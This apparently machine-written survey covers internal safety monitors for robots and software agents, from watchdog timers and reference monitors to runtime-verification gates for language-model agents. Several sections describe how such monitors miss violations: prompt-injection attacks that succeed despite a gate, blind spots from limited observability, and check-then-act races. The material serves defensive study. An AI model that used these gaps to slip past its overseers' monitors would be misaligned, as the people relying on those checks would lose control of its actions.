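# Independent internal monitors in autonomous systems

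## What an internal monitor is and where the idea comes from

An internal monitor is a part of an autonomous system that checks the behaviour of the rest of the system against a specification and raises an alarm or steps in when the two differ. Engineers put monitors in vehicles, robots and software agents, usually because the part that makes the decisions is too complicated to verify completely. The monitor only has to recognise when the job is going wrong, which is often, though not always, easier than doing the job.

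Serve Robotics runs pavement delivery robots in several American cities. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, by its head of safety (Streeter, 2026), describes how learned models interpret the robot's surroundings and inform its driving, while a rule-based "guardrail" system keeps it within fixed limits. The article doesn't detail the mechanism, but Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, a component of a navigation package for robots, illustrates how such a system can work.

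In a delivery robot that uses the Collision Monitor, the planner works out a path to the customer's door, and a controller turns the path into speed commands. Each command passes through the monitor before it reaches the wheels. The monitor takes its data directly from laser scanners, depth cameras or sonar, not from the planner's map, and counts the obstacle points inside zones the builder has defined around the robot. If more than a set number fall in a stop zone, the robot halts until they clear. If too many fall in a slowdown zone, the monitor cuts the robot's top speed by a set percentage. Another setting estimates the time to a collision and slows the robot to keep that time at or above a chosen minimum, such as two seconds. When several zones trigger at once, the monitor applies the most restrictive response. It can therefore stop the robot even if the planner keeps proposing a path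 through an obstacle.

The planner and controller here form the *main system*, which plans and chooses actions. The Collision Monitor is the *monitor*, which judges the main system's behaviour. "Do not move while there are more than N obstacle points in this zone" is a *norm*, a statement of what the system must, may or must not do. The monitor reaches a *verdict* when it tests the situation against the norm, and cutting the speed to zero is an *intervention*. A monitor can also reach a verdict without intervening. For example, Nav2 includes a Collision Detector, which watches similar zones but only publishes a message, so that a builder can flash a light or sound an alarm without changing the robot's speed.

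A monitor can err by letting a breach of the norm pass (a missed violation) or by flagging acceptable behaviour (a false alarm). *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) describes a rule that stopped a robot based on its lateral distance from pedestrians. The rule missed none of 73,026 unsafe events, but at best 32% of its stop signals coincided with real danger, and it held the robot still with nobody inside the threshold distance for 22–52% of the time. The rule used annotated positions, which excluded sensor error, so the false alarms occurred because the norm itself was too crude.

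### From a timer to a judge

The simplest monitor in common use, the watchdog timer, uses no information about what the main system is trying to do. It is a small counter, often a separate circuit on or near the processor, that runs for a fixed interval, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute. The main program must keep resetting the counter before the interval runs out, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop and the timer forces a corrective action, such as switching off motors and heaters, rebooting the computer, or doing one after the other.

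A reset proves only that some piece of code ran recently, not that it did anything sensible. A robot can keep resetting its watchdog on schedule while driving into a canal. Some timers accept a reset only within a certain time window, which catches a program that is looping too fast. Some programs send the reset only after passing tests of their own memory, temperature or running processes. But the main system is then testing itself, and a fault that corrupts the tests can let the resets continue.

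More informative monitors compare the main system's actions with something in the world, as the Collision Monitor does, or with what else the system is doing at the time. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes a mobile robot that uses separate software packages to control its wheels and arm. An external monitor tracked whether the robot had accepted a driving goal and rejected a request to move the arm while the robot drove. In another scenario, it rejected a request to open the gripper after the robot had picked up a box. Rejecting the arm request did not interrupt the drive, and the planner and controllers did not need to be modified.

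A monitor can have complex internals and still apply a simple rule rather than exercise judgment. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a nuclear inspection robot as a "cognitive agent", a program that reasons with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its norm was to stop immediately if an obstacle was within 5 cm, so it reached each verdict by comparing the smallest laser reading with a number. This simplicity is a strength because it let Benjumea and colleagues use a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, to verify that the agent meets the requirement.

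A *judgmental agent*, by contrast, is a monitor that has to interpret a situation before it can reach a verdict. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that calls for one, in which military robots are guarding a resource and an adversary probes the area. The robots can stay still and hidden, respond with minimal force, or respond with full force. To decide whether their response was reasonable, a monitor would need some understanding of what the probe meant, what was at stake and what a sensible person would call proportionate. Such a monitor can apply norms that can't be expressed as thresholds, but it can't realistically be checked exhaustively, as the 5 cm rule could.

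### Security, functional safety and self-assessment

The clearest early account of what a monitor needs came from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list can be laid out as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might access along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

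Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, and it must run on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise there is no basis for certifying that it works.

These requirements are harder to meet than they sound. Anderson applied them to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But whenever the program needed input or output, the operating system acted on its behalf, and the hardware suspended the memory check for most of that work, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor is 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, which is too large to test completely. The system was also open to tampering, since a number of penetration exercises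 had already succeeded.

However, a reference monitor only checks whether a program is allowed to access an object. A delivery robot's planner is allowed to use the wheels, but the way it uses them can be dangerous. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure could hurt people, was concerned with this kind of danger.

Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) includes a technique called the *safety bag*. A safety bag is an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main computer's. It checks only that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions", so it would not stop a robot from delivering dinner to the wrong house if the robot did so safely. If the main computer is heading into a hazardous state, either the safety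 bag or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one. Many later designs hand over to a simple fallback controller.

Giving the safety bag a different specification can protect against omissions in the main one. If the specification for a railway signalling computer leaves out a dangerous case, a second team that programs faithfully from the same document will leave it out too, and the two programs will agree when compared. IEC lists writing several versions of a program from one specification as a separate technique, and acknowledges that it does not avoid errors in interpreting the specification. The people who specify a safety bag start from what would be dangerous, so they may not repeat an omission in the main specification. They could still do so if both teams have the same mistaken idea of the hazard.

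A safety bag does not need to follow the main system's reasoning, but Wallace (2005), in *S-Assess*, argued that a monitor for software agents should be able to. An external monitor can request an agent's plan in advance, but this works only if the agent cooperates. It can instead watch the agent's visible actions, but then it detects errors only after they happen, may miss actions out of view, and cannot detect bad reasoning that has not yet led to an action. A monitor inside the agent can examine the options before the agent commits to one, and reject the bad ones.

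S-Assess was an early attempt at this, a set of 62 rules for agents written in Soar, a rule-based architecture. At each step the agent proposes and ranks some goals or actions, and S-Assess interrupts before the agent chooses one. It keeps a tree of what the agent has done so far, tentatively adds each candidate to it, and compares the result with a second tree that specifies each goal's steps, their order and which are compulsory. In Wallace's example of a simulated fighter pilot, engaging the enemy means destroying the lead aircraft and then the wingman. Once the agent has destroyed the lead, S-Assess allows an attack on the wingman and rejects a return home. The agent then takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate. If none remains, S-Assess raises an exception, and the designer must have decided in advance whether the agent should wait, draw on more general knowledge or ask a person.

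Wallace tested this on a simple agent that had to satisfy its hunger using six actions, which it could try in any order and repeat, for example by preheating the oven over and over. The agent performed the task 50 times under each of six sets of constraints, and S-Assess kept it within them every time. Success was to be expected in a world that small. S-Assess shared the agent's working memory, so the agent's designer had to make sure that the agent never overwrote the monitor's data. Wallace thought this trivial for most agents and planned a stronger barrier. Moving the monitor inwards gave it a better view of the agent but less protection, and by Anderson's standard the design plainly fails the first requirement.

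### Monitors for agents that learn

In October 2017 a NATO research group met in Prague to discuss autonomous agents that would defend military computer networks. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner wrote the section on how to keep such an agent from becoming a "killer robot". Some of their remedies are external limits, such as mechanical governors, caps on resources and manual overrides. Others depend on rules that the agent carries with it, so they asked whether the agent could tell if those rules had been corrupted, and what it should do then. They suggested partitioning the ruleset off from anything the agent can affect, so that any change to it makes the agent immediately destroy itself, and perhaps the device it controls.

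The suggestion that an agent should destroy itself if its ruleset changes takes up a couple of sentences, with no design or experiment behind it. It would discourage an agent from rewriting its own rules, but a legitimate update is also a change, so somebody would need a safe way to make one. An attacker who could alter a single character of the ruleset could also destroy the machine, which may be tolerable for software on a network but not for a vehicle at speed. An intact ruleset is also no help when the inputs are wrong, as Blowers, Harney and Wehner recognised. They asked what would happen to an agent that follows the Geneva Convention if the sensors it uses to identify humans fail, or to a car that someone has tricked into taking pavements for roads. They wanted research into judgment logic that would sit on independent devices and differ between them, since identical devices (their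 example was network gateways) can all make the same mistake at once.

A system that keeps learning after release may stop behaving as it did when it passed testing. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) therefore proposes using "watchdog AI" agents to test the system throughout its life.

Unlike a watchdog timer, this kind of watchdog treats the main system as a black box, observes its inputs and outputs, and can block its actions. Abbass and colleagues divide the norms for a behaviour *v* into hard constraints, *g(v)* ≤ 0, and soft constraints, *h(v)* ≤ 0. An action that breaks a hard constraint is not permissible, while one that breaks only soft constraints is permissible but inefficient. For example, a speed limit outside a school could be a hard constraint, while a comfortable cornering rate is a soft one that a car may exceed in an emergency.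 Checking an action against these constraints takes little computation.

The watchdog also runs experiments in which it disconnects the main system from its motors, feeds it invented situations and records what the system would have done. Researchers test the temperament of guide dogs in much the same way, without seeing inside the dog's head. The hard part is finding the situations that would provoke a particular bad behaviour. Abbass and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can solve every case. They propose sharing the search among a swarm of watchdogs, with a "shepherd" agent that directs them and adjusts their settings.

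This is close to the opposite of Wallace's position on where a monitor should sit. Abbass and colleagues remark that we do not need access to other people's brains to know whether their actions are right or wrong. They can answer one of Wallace's objections with the output gate, which holds an action back before it reaches the world. The gate does not deal with a long series of harmless-looking actions that add up to harm. Abbass and colleagues admit that the number of combinations could overwhelm the watchdogs and that there is no easy fix. The watchdog must also duplicate some of the main system's perception, and the part that controls the gate has to work fast enough not to delay the main system. The watchdog starts with no information about the main system, so it must either restrict that system severely at first or test it very hard. Abbass and colleagues built none of this, and they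 left the detailed design of the shepherd for later.

The current commercial name for something similar is "guardian agent". The research firm Gartner coined the term for products that keep companies' AI agents on task and within bounds, according to a March 2026 report by IT Brew.

### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who builds a monitor has to choose the norm it checks behavior against. The norm can be a distance, a tree of permitted steps or an idea of proportionate force, but a machine can test distance far more reliably than proportionality.

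Monitors differ in how much they share with the main system. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a monitor for unmanned ground vehicles that is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems, so engineers can test it separately. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* describes a cheaper monitor that runs on the same computer as the main controller but has its own specification, programming language and partition. The Collision Monitor also runs on an ordinary processor and, according to Nav2, has no hard real-time safety certification.

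That choice partly determines what information the monitor receives. It can have the main system's outgoing commands, data from its own sensors or the main system's reasoning, though access to that reasoning usually requires a closer connection to the main system. The designer also has to decide what the monitor may do, from sending a message to slowing the robot, vetoing an action or taking over, and how many needless stops the owner will tolerate.

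Finally, somebody has to check the monitor. Anderson wanted it to be small enough for people to check in full. Abbass and colleagues have a shepherd oversee the watchdogs. In some settings, a human also oversees the shepherd, though the human would be much slower than the shepherd or the watchdogs.

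## Turning expected behaviour into rules a monitor can test

A monitor can test a norm only after someone has restated it as conditions the monitor can observe. Suppose a company uses a software agent to repair its servers. The agent can read logs, restart programs and delete data, and the company wants it to take no destructive action unless a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system that staff can restore) exists and someone has given approval in the last ten minutes. An employee would understand this instruction immediately, but a rule for a program must also specify which actions are destructive, what proves an approval, and when to check.

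Runtime verification, the field of computer science that checks running programs against specifications, has a standard way to turn expected behaviour into testable rules. The monitor receives *events*, which are records of what the agent did or asked to do, each with a time and some details. A *trace* is the sequence of events so far. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no test on an event, such as "is this a request to delete data?" After each event, the monitor updates its memory and can give a verdict. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor as a set of states, a starting state, a function that determines the next state from the current one and the latest observation, and a function that assigns a verdict (or none) to each state.

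### The approval rule as a state machine

The approval rule needs three predicates, which identify completed checkpoints, approvals and requests for destructive actions. The monitor must store whether a checkpoint exists and when the latest approval came, so it needs four states.

The monitor starts in *Neither*. A completed checkpoint moves it to *Checkpoint only*, and an approval moves it to *Approval only*. From either of those, the missing event moves it to *Ready*. Ten minutes after the latest approval, a timer moves it from *Ready* to *Checkpoint only*, or from *Approval only* to *Neither*. A new approval restarts the timer. The monitor permits a destructive request in *Ready* and rejects it in the other three states, and the request never changes the state.

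| Trace | Events | State at the request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 10:00 checkpoint, 10:02 approval, 10:07 delete | *Ready* | Permit |
| No approval | 10:00 checkpoint, 10:07 delete | *Checkpoint only* | Reject |
| Stale approval | 10:00 checkpoint, 10:02 approval, 10:15 delete | *Checkpoint only*, since 10:12 | Reject |

If somebody approves again at 10:16 in the last trace, the monitor returns to *Ready* and permits a deletion at 10:17.

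Writing the rule this way exposes choices that the English sentence left open. One approval covers any number of deletions for ten minutes, including deletions the approver never thought about. A checkpoint from last year satisfies the rule as well as one from this morning. The company has to decide whether to tie each approval to a named action and cancel it once that action has run.

Ferrando tested a similar rule, in which an agent may repair a system only if an approval came within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. A step is a tool request or a successful completion, so the limits depend on how much the agent does rather than how much time passes. An approval could be an hour old after one slow step, or expire within a second during a burst of log reads. If the builder stops sending log reads to the monitor to save effort, old approvals can still count as recent.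 Ferrando notes that a limit in minutes would need a monitor that reads timestamps.

The wording of a norm determines how a rejected request affects later ones. If the norm is that the agent never *requests* an unapproved deletion, one bad request breaks it permanently, and a monitor that blocks whenever its norm is broken would block everything afterwards, including harmless work. The four-state machine instead uses the norm that no unapproved deletion *takes place*, so a blocked request breaks nothing, and the agent can get approval and try again. Ferrando points out that clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection is not a safe substitute, because it could erase an approval or, worse, the record that somebody had withdrawn one.

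### Safety and liveness

The approval rule is a *safety property*, a norm of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A breach occurs at a definite moment, here when an unapproved deletion runs, and nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. A *liveness property* has the form "something good eventually happens", for example "the agent eventually reports what it did". No finite trace can violate this norm, since the report could still come later.

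Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) state the two definitions formally in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. *P(σ)* means that trace *σ* satisfies the norm.

- *P* is a safety property if every trace *σ* that violates it has a finite beginning *σ′* such that every continuation of *σ′* also violates it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace *σ* has some continuation that satisfies it.

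Many norms have both a safety part and a liveness part. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, if the rule is "the agent reports within an hour of finishing", the agent breaches it as soon as the hour runs out without a report.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor which can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, not future steps or other ways the run could have gone. If a trace violates the norm now but the right continuation would satisfy it, the monitor must still forbid the trace, because the program might stop there. This also forbids the good continuation. The monitor must also reject every violating run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet both conditions.

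Schneider's simplest example is a two-state machine for the norm "send no messages after reading a file". The machine starts in a state that allows everything and moves at the first file read to a second state, where sending messages is forbidden. This norm is often a stand-in for the one people care about, that secrets in the file should not leak. Whether information leaked depends on what the program would have sent had the file been different, so a monitor that observes a single run cannot enforce this second norm exactly. It has to enforce a stricter rule, which will block some harmless messages.

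The converse of the theorem is false, because a halting monitor can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can detect a breach but can't prevent it. The one-hour report has the same problem. The ten-minute approval doesn't, because its expiry only removes a permission, and the monitor can still block the deletion.

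### Monitors that edit

A monitor might do more than halt the program. In *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), the monitor can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. The monitor must be *sound*, meaning that the resulting run always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the advantage of edit automata over halting monitors with a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. A customer who takes apples before paying breaks the rule only until they pay, so the rule is not a safety property. If a halting monitor lets a customer take apples, the customer may never pay, but if it intervenes, it may stop someone who would have paid. An edit automaton can hold back the "take" action until the customer pays and then release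 both actions together.

The 2003 report shows that, when runs always end, an edit automaton can enforce any norm that a program can decide, provided that doing nothing satisfies the norm. The automaton holds back the program's actions until the trace so far is valid, then releases them. The 2005 paper extends the analysis to runs that may go on forever. For these, the method works if every valid endless run keeps reaching points where the trace so far is valid. It fails for "every opened file is eventually closed" if a program always opens a new file before closing the previous one. The program obeys the norm, but at least one file is always open, so the automaton would never release anything more.

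A monitor has this extra power only if it can delay actions. The 2003 report shows that editing lets a monitor enforce nothing beyond safety properties when each valid action has to go through before the program produces its next one and the program can do anything in any order. Software agents are often in this situation because they usually need the result of one tool call before they choose another. Some actions can't be delayed without changing what they do. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide to undo the sending.

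### What can be guaranteed for agents that use tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how much of this theory still applies when the program is a language model that sends email, moves money and edits files. The monitor is a gate that can allow, block or replace each tool call before it takes effect. Ray's running example is an assistant with three norms. It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

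Four assumptions of the older theory may no longer hold: that effects are reversible, that actions carry a limited amount of data, that predicates are always right, and that nobody hostile influences what the program proposes. Ray treats them separately and offers no single theorem covering all four.

When effects are irreversible, the gate loses the advantage of editing. For example, a norm may require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate must allow or block it immediately. If the gate allows the payment, it can't retract it, and if it blocks the payment, it disrupts a sequence that would have satisfied the norm. Ray proves that, when its predicates are correct, a gate enforces exactly the safety properties that its memory can represent, apart from the empty norm that no behaviour satisfies.

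When data is unbounded, rules are harder to analyse than to run. The assistant might pay any number of people, so the gate keeps a running total for each recipient, which is easy. It is harder to check whether a set of rules could ever block anything, which is a basic test for mistakes. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can do this check for every rule set. An algorithm exists if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits, never with each other. Daily caps and revocation both fit these restrictions.

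The email norm is harder because no simple test can decide whether a message "contains personal information". The gate has to use a fallible judge, typically a language model that scores each message, and block messages that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but raises more false alarms. For each rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum false-alarm rate, and no combination of judges using the same information can go below it.

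Ray's certificate sets the threshold using a sample of known violations. It guarantees that the chance of an unsafe task is at most *δ*, a limit the builder picks. If a task has *H* steps, the simplest method allows a missed-violation rate of *δ/H* at each step, so a 1% limit over 20 steps means 0.05% per step. The builder can avoid this division by calibrating on whole tasks.

The guarantee holds on average over tasks and over the samples the builder might have drawn, so it gives no assurance about a particular task. It also holds only if the violations that occur in use resemble those in the sample. A gate that blocks everything satisfies the guarantee, so meeting it doesn't ensure that the agent is useful.

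That last possibility came up in Ray's own tests, in which 23 judges scored 132 instructions, 35 of them violations, from AgentDojo, a test suite for tool-using agents. With a 5% limit on missed violations, the method set every judge to block everything. This probably had more to do with the size of the sample than with the judges. Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which leaves 17 or 18 violations, and the usual form of the method needs at least 19 to certify 5% even if the judge misses none of them. With a 10% limit, a gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. The judges saw bare instructions, not tool calls in context, so the rates could be quite different in a working agent.

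Scores on a fixed list also leave out how the agent responds to being blocked. Ray describes two systems with identical judge scores and identical behaviour without a gate, so no amount of data collected without the gate can distinguish them. After a block, one stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation.

Ray therefore ran an agent with the gate in place on 949 tasks containing text planted to misdirect it. A gate using a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and the agent's success at its real tasks fell from 25% to 18%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gate intervened in 12% of calls and 30 attacks still succeeded, a drop from 45 that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller model's gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to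 the gate changing what the agent did next, though variation between runs could also explain some of them unless the agent was deterministic.

If outsiders can influence the text a judge reads, a certificate calibrated on ordinary cases no longer holds unless the builder can prove a limit on how much that influence can raise the rate of missed violations.

### What the monitor has to observe

A correct rule is no use if the monitor does not receive the events the rule depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition for this failure, which is that two histories look the same to the monitor but require different verdicts. No monitor with that view can be right about both. It can reject both to be safe, but it will then raise false alarms.

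Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets several monitors check the same agent. Software adapters record events at the points where the agent calls tools or contacts other agents. AgenticRV sends each monitor only the fields chosen for it, in the form it needs, and translates its verdict into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. A policy then combines the verdicts and determines the response. Some adapters only observe, so a rejection prevents an action only if the adapter holds the request until the monitors return their verdicts.

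The main experiment used two monitors. The timing monitor checked when approvals and checkpoints occurred, along with a true-or-false label for whether a report contained a secret. The report monitor received only the report's text and destination, which the timing monitor did not receive. Ferrando scripted seven sequences with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six ran. Each monitor alone let two through, but together they blocked all six. The timing monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret that carried the wrong label. The report monitor missed the repairs with absent or stale approvals. No configuration blocked a safe request.

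A second experiment tested eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe, with approvals that each applied to a particular incident. With the full view, the monitors made no errors. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, the monitor let through a report about incident B because of an approval for incident A. When the monitor could no longer observe the part of the system that the approval events came from, it blocked both legitimate reports.

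Ferrando wrote the rules, the requests and the labels, so the full system's perfect scores are unsurprising. The failures provide the useful evidence, and they follow directly from what each monitor could not observe. The experiments do not show how often a real agent would make unsafe requests. Ferrando also ran a small language model in the loop, but only once in each of four scenarios.

Even a monitor with a complete view can reliably prevent forbidden actions only if every action passes through the gate, as with Anderson's reference monitor. It also requires that nothing else happen between the check and the action. For example, if an approval covers only one deletion and the gate checks two requests at the same time, both could pass on the same approval.

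### When part of the behaviour is out of view

Sometimes the monitor cannot have a complete view. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes robots that move between offices under the norm that no robot may enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors, so the monitor needs a third verdict, "unknown", besides "violated" and "fulfilled".

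A monitor that misses some events can still prove that a robot broke a prohibition or met an obligation, because one sighting of the forbidden or required action is enough. To confirm that all the robots obeyed a prohibition, or that a robot failed to meet an obligation, the monitor has to know about every action.

Criado and Such's monitor deduces some of the actions its cameras miss. In their example, robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E, and every robot moves at each step. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 leaving A, but no camera records the other two moves. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A in the first step. Robot 1 was in A when that step began, so robot 3 broke the norm against entering an occupied office. Robot 2 could only have gone from D to A or E. Both were occupied, so the monitor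 can conclude that robot 2 also broke the norm, even though the cameras don't show which one it entered.

The simulations testing this had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The right-hand column includes cases where the monitor detected that a robot had broken the norm but did not identify which move broke it.

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from observed moves alone | Violations detected with deduction |
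|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

These figures are for a fast approximate method. An exhaustive search of every combination of possible moves did about as well in small versions of the office world and better in more complicated simulated worlds, but the computation it needs grows exponentially. Both methods avoid false alarms only because the monitor has a correct map and knows exactly what each action does. That assumption would not hold for a delivery robot that a stranger could carry upstairs.

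The alternatives are to add more monitors or to replace the norm with one that the existing monitors can check. Both have drawbacks, and Criado and Such note that an online marketplace can't rewrite trading law to make it easier to monitor. More monitoring may not bring perfect compliance. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) shows that when agents break norms strategically and monitoring takes effort, no stable outcome has perfect enforcement, because agents would stop monitoring if there were no violations to catch.

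### Norms that need interpretation

"Respect the user's intent" is difficult for a different reason, which is that the same tool calls can follow or violate it depending on what the user meant. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old reports and it deletes 400 files. That may be exactly right if the user meant everything before this year, but a serious mistake if the user meant the drafts. By Ferrando's condition, a monitor that receives only tool calls can't tell these cases apart. Giving it the conversation as well may supply the missing information, but then something has to interpret the conversation.

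One response is to test a substitute. The approval rule uses a person's confirmation of an action as a substitute for their intent, so the monitor doesn't have to work out whether they would want it. This works badly if people approve without reading. Another response is to keep the explicit rule and leave only the difficult predicate to a judge, as Ray does with "contains personal information". A third is to give the whole question to a judgmental agent, such as a language model that reads the trace and decides whether the behaviour was acceptable.

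Predicates that seem simple can present the same difficulty. Schneider warned that the rule about messages and files works only if the "send" predicate covers every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. "Destructive" is even harder to test for, because although a delete command is easy to recognise, an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it or by changing a setting so that another program deletes it later.

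A monitor can sometimes answer part of a question about intent by checking a record. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In one case of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier half the time, which is no better than guessing. One with 3 billion did so 56% of the time, and one with 7 billion 97%. A system could instead label text by its source when it arrives. If it does so reliably, an explicit rule can test the label without a judge.

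### The costs of rules and of judgement

The strongest reason to prefer explicit rules is that people can check them thoroughly in advance, as with the inspection robot's 5 cm rule. Ferrando compared the timing monitor with a separately written program on all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, and the two agreed on every verdict. A rule also gives the same verdict each time, and the company can find out which condition failed. Running the monitor adds little delay. In Ferrando's timing tests, a trivial workflow took 0.2 milliseconds on its own and 1.3 milliseconds with the framework and one monitor that did no real checking. The difference hardly matters when the agent spends seconds waiting for a language model.

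Writing and maintaining the rules takes human effort. For an example with six tools, Ferrando had to write the rule itself, specify 17 data fields, and write more than a hundred lines of code to connect one monitor. Rules also go out of date. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that help run a vaccination programme. Eligibility can change whenever a new variant appears, and national, local and medical policies overlap and sometimes conflict. One patient lives in a different country from the clinic where he is registered, and asks for an early appointment because he cares for a vulnerable relative. Somebody has to foresee such cases, or the monitor will consistently apply the wrong rule to them.

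A judge can handle cases that no written rule covers, and can read the carer's explanation. But the builder has to accept that it will miss some violations and block some acceptable actions. The builder also has to collect examples of violations to measure these errors, and measure them again when the agent or its work changes. Ray's results suggest that, with weak judges and few examples, keeping the rate of missed violations low can mean blocking most of what the agent tries to do.

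The judge and the approval rule can work together, but the effect of the judge's mistakes depends on how the two are connected. Schneider showed that when several halting monitors run side by side, the system obeys all of their norms. So if the judge can only add rejections to those of the approval rule, its mistakes cannot let through an unapproved deletion, although its false alarms add to the rule's. If the judge instead decides which actions count as destructive, the approval rule depends on the judge, because any deletion the judge fails to recognise is never checked for approval.

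## Why a monitor that shares faults with the main system protects less

Suppose a delivery robot's main system fails to stop in one of every thousand situations where it should, and its monitor also misses one in a thousand. Both will fail together only once in a million such situations if their failures are *independent*, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. They will fail together more often if the same conditions impair both. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the main system's camera, for example, will often hide the pedestrian from the monitor's camera too. Even systems that share no components can be prone to fail in the same situations.

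Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give an expression for the true figure, which Littlewood and Miller published in 1989. It applies to a system with two parts, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. A *demand* is a situation in which one of them needs to do so. The probability that both fail on a demand is

pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

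- pfdA and pfdB are the parts' *probabilities of failure on demand*, that is, each part's chance of failing on a demand picked at random from those the system will meet in use.
- θA and θB describe how difficult each demand is. For a particular demand *x*, θA(*x*) is the probability that a part developed in the way A was developed would fail on *x*. The average of θA over all demands is pfdA.
- Cov(θA, θB) is the covariance of the two, which is the average of θA × θB over all demands minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well.

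Suppose that 99% of demands are easy and 1% are hard, and that the two parts are equally good.

| Demands | Share of all demands | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

The product of the two pfds is about 1.2 in a million, and the covariance adds about 99 in a million. Both parts therefore fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, some 83 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across demands. In this example, A and B fail independently on any one demand, and their failures are correlated across demands only because the same demands are hard for both.

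The monitor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a poor guide to how much it helps. The monitor, B, fails on about 1 demand in 900 overall, but on 1 in 11 of the demands where the main system, A, fails, because most of those demands are hard for both. If the demands that are hard for B were a different 1% from those that are hard for A, both would fail on only about 0.2 demands in a million, fewer than if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to give a monitor a different kind of sensor from the main system's.

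Usually nobody knows the covariance, and it is hardest to measure in highly reliable systems, where it matters most. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a single system would run for over 100,000 years on average before failing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems this reliable.

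### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will fail independently. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately do fail independently.

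Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to determine from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile, which involved checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program also had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

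Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

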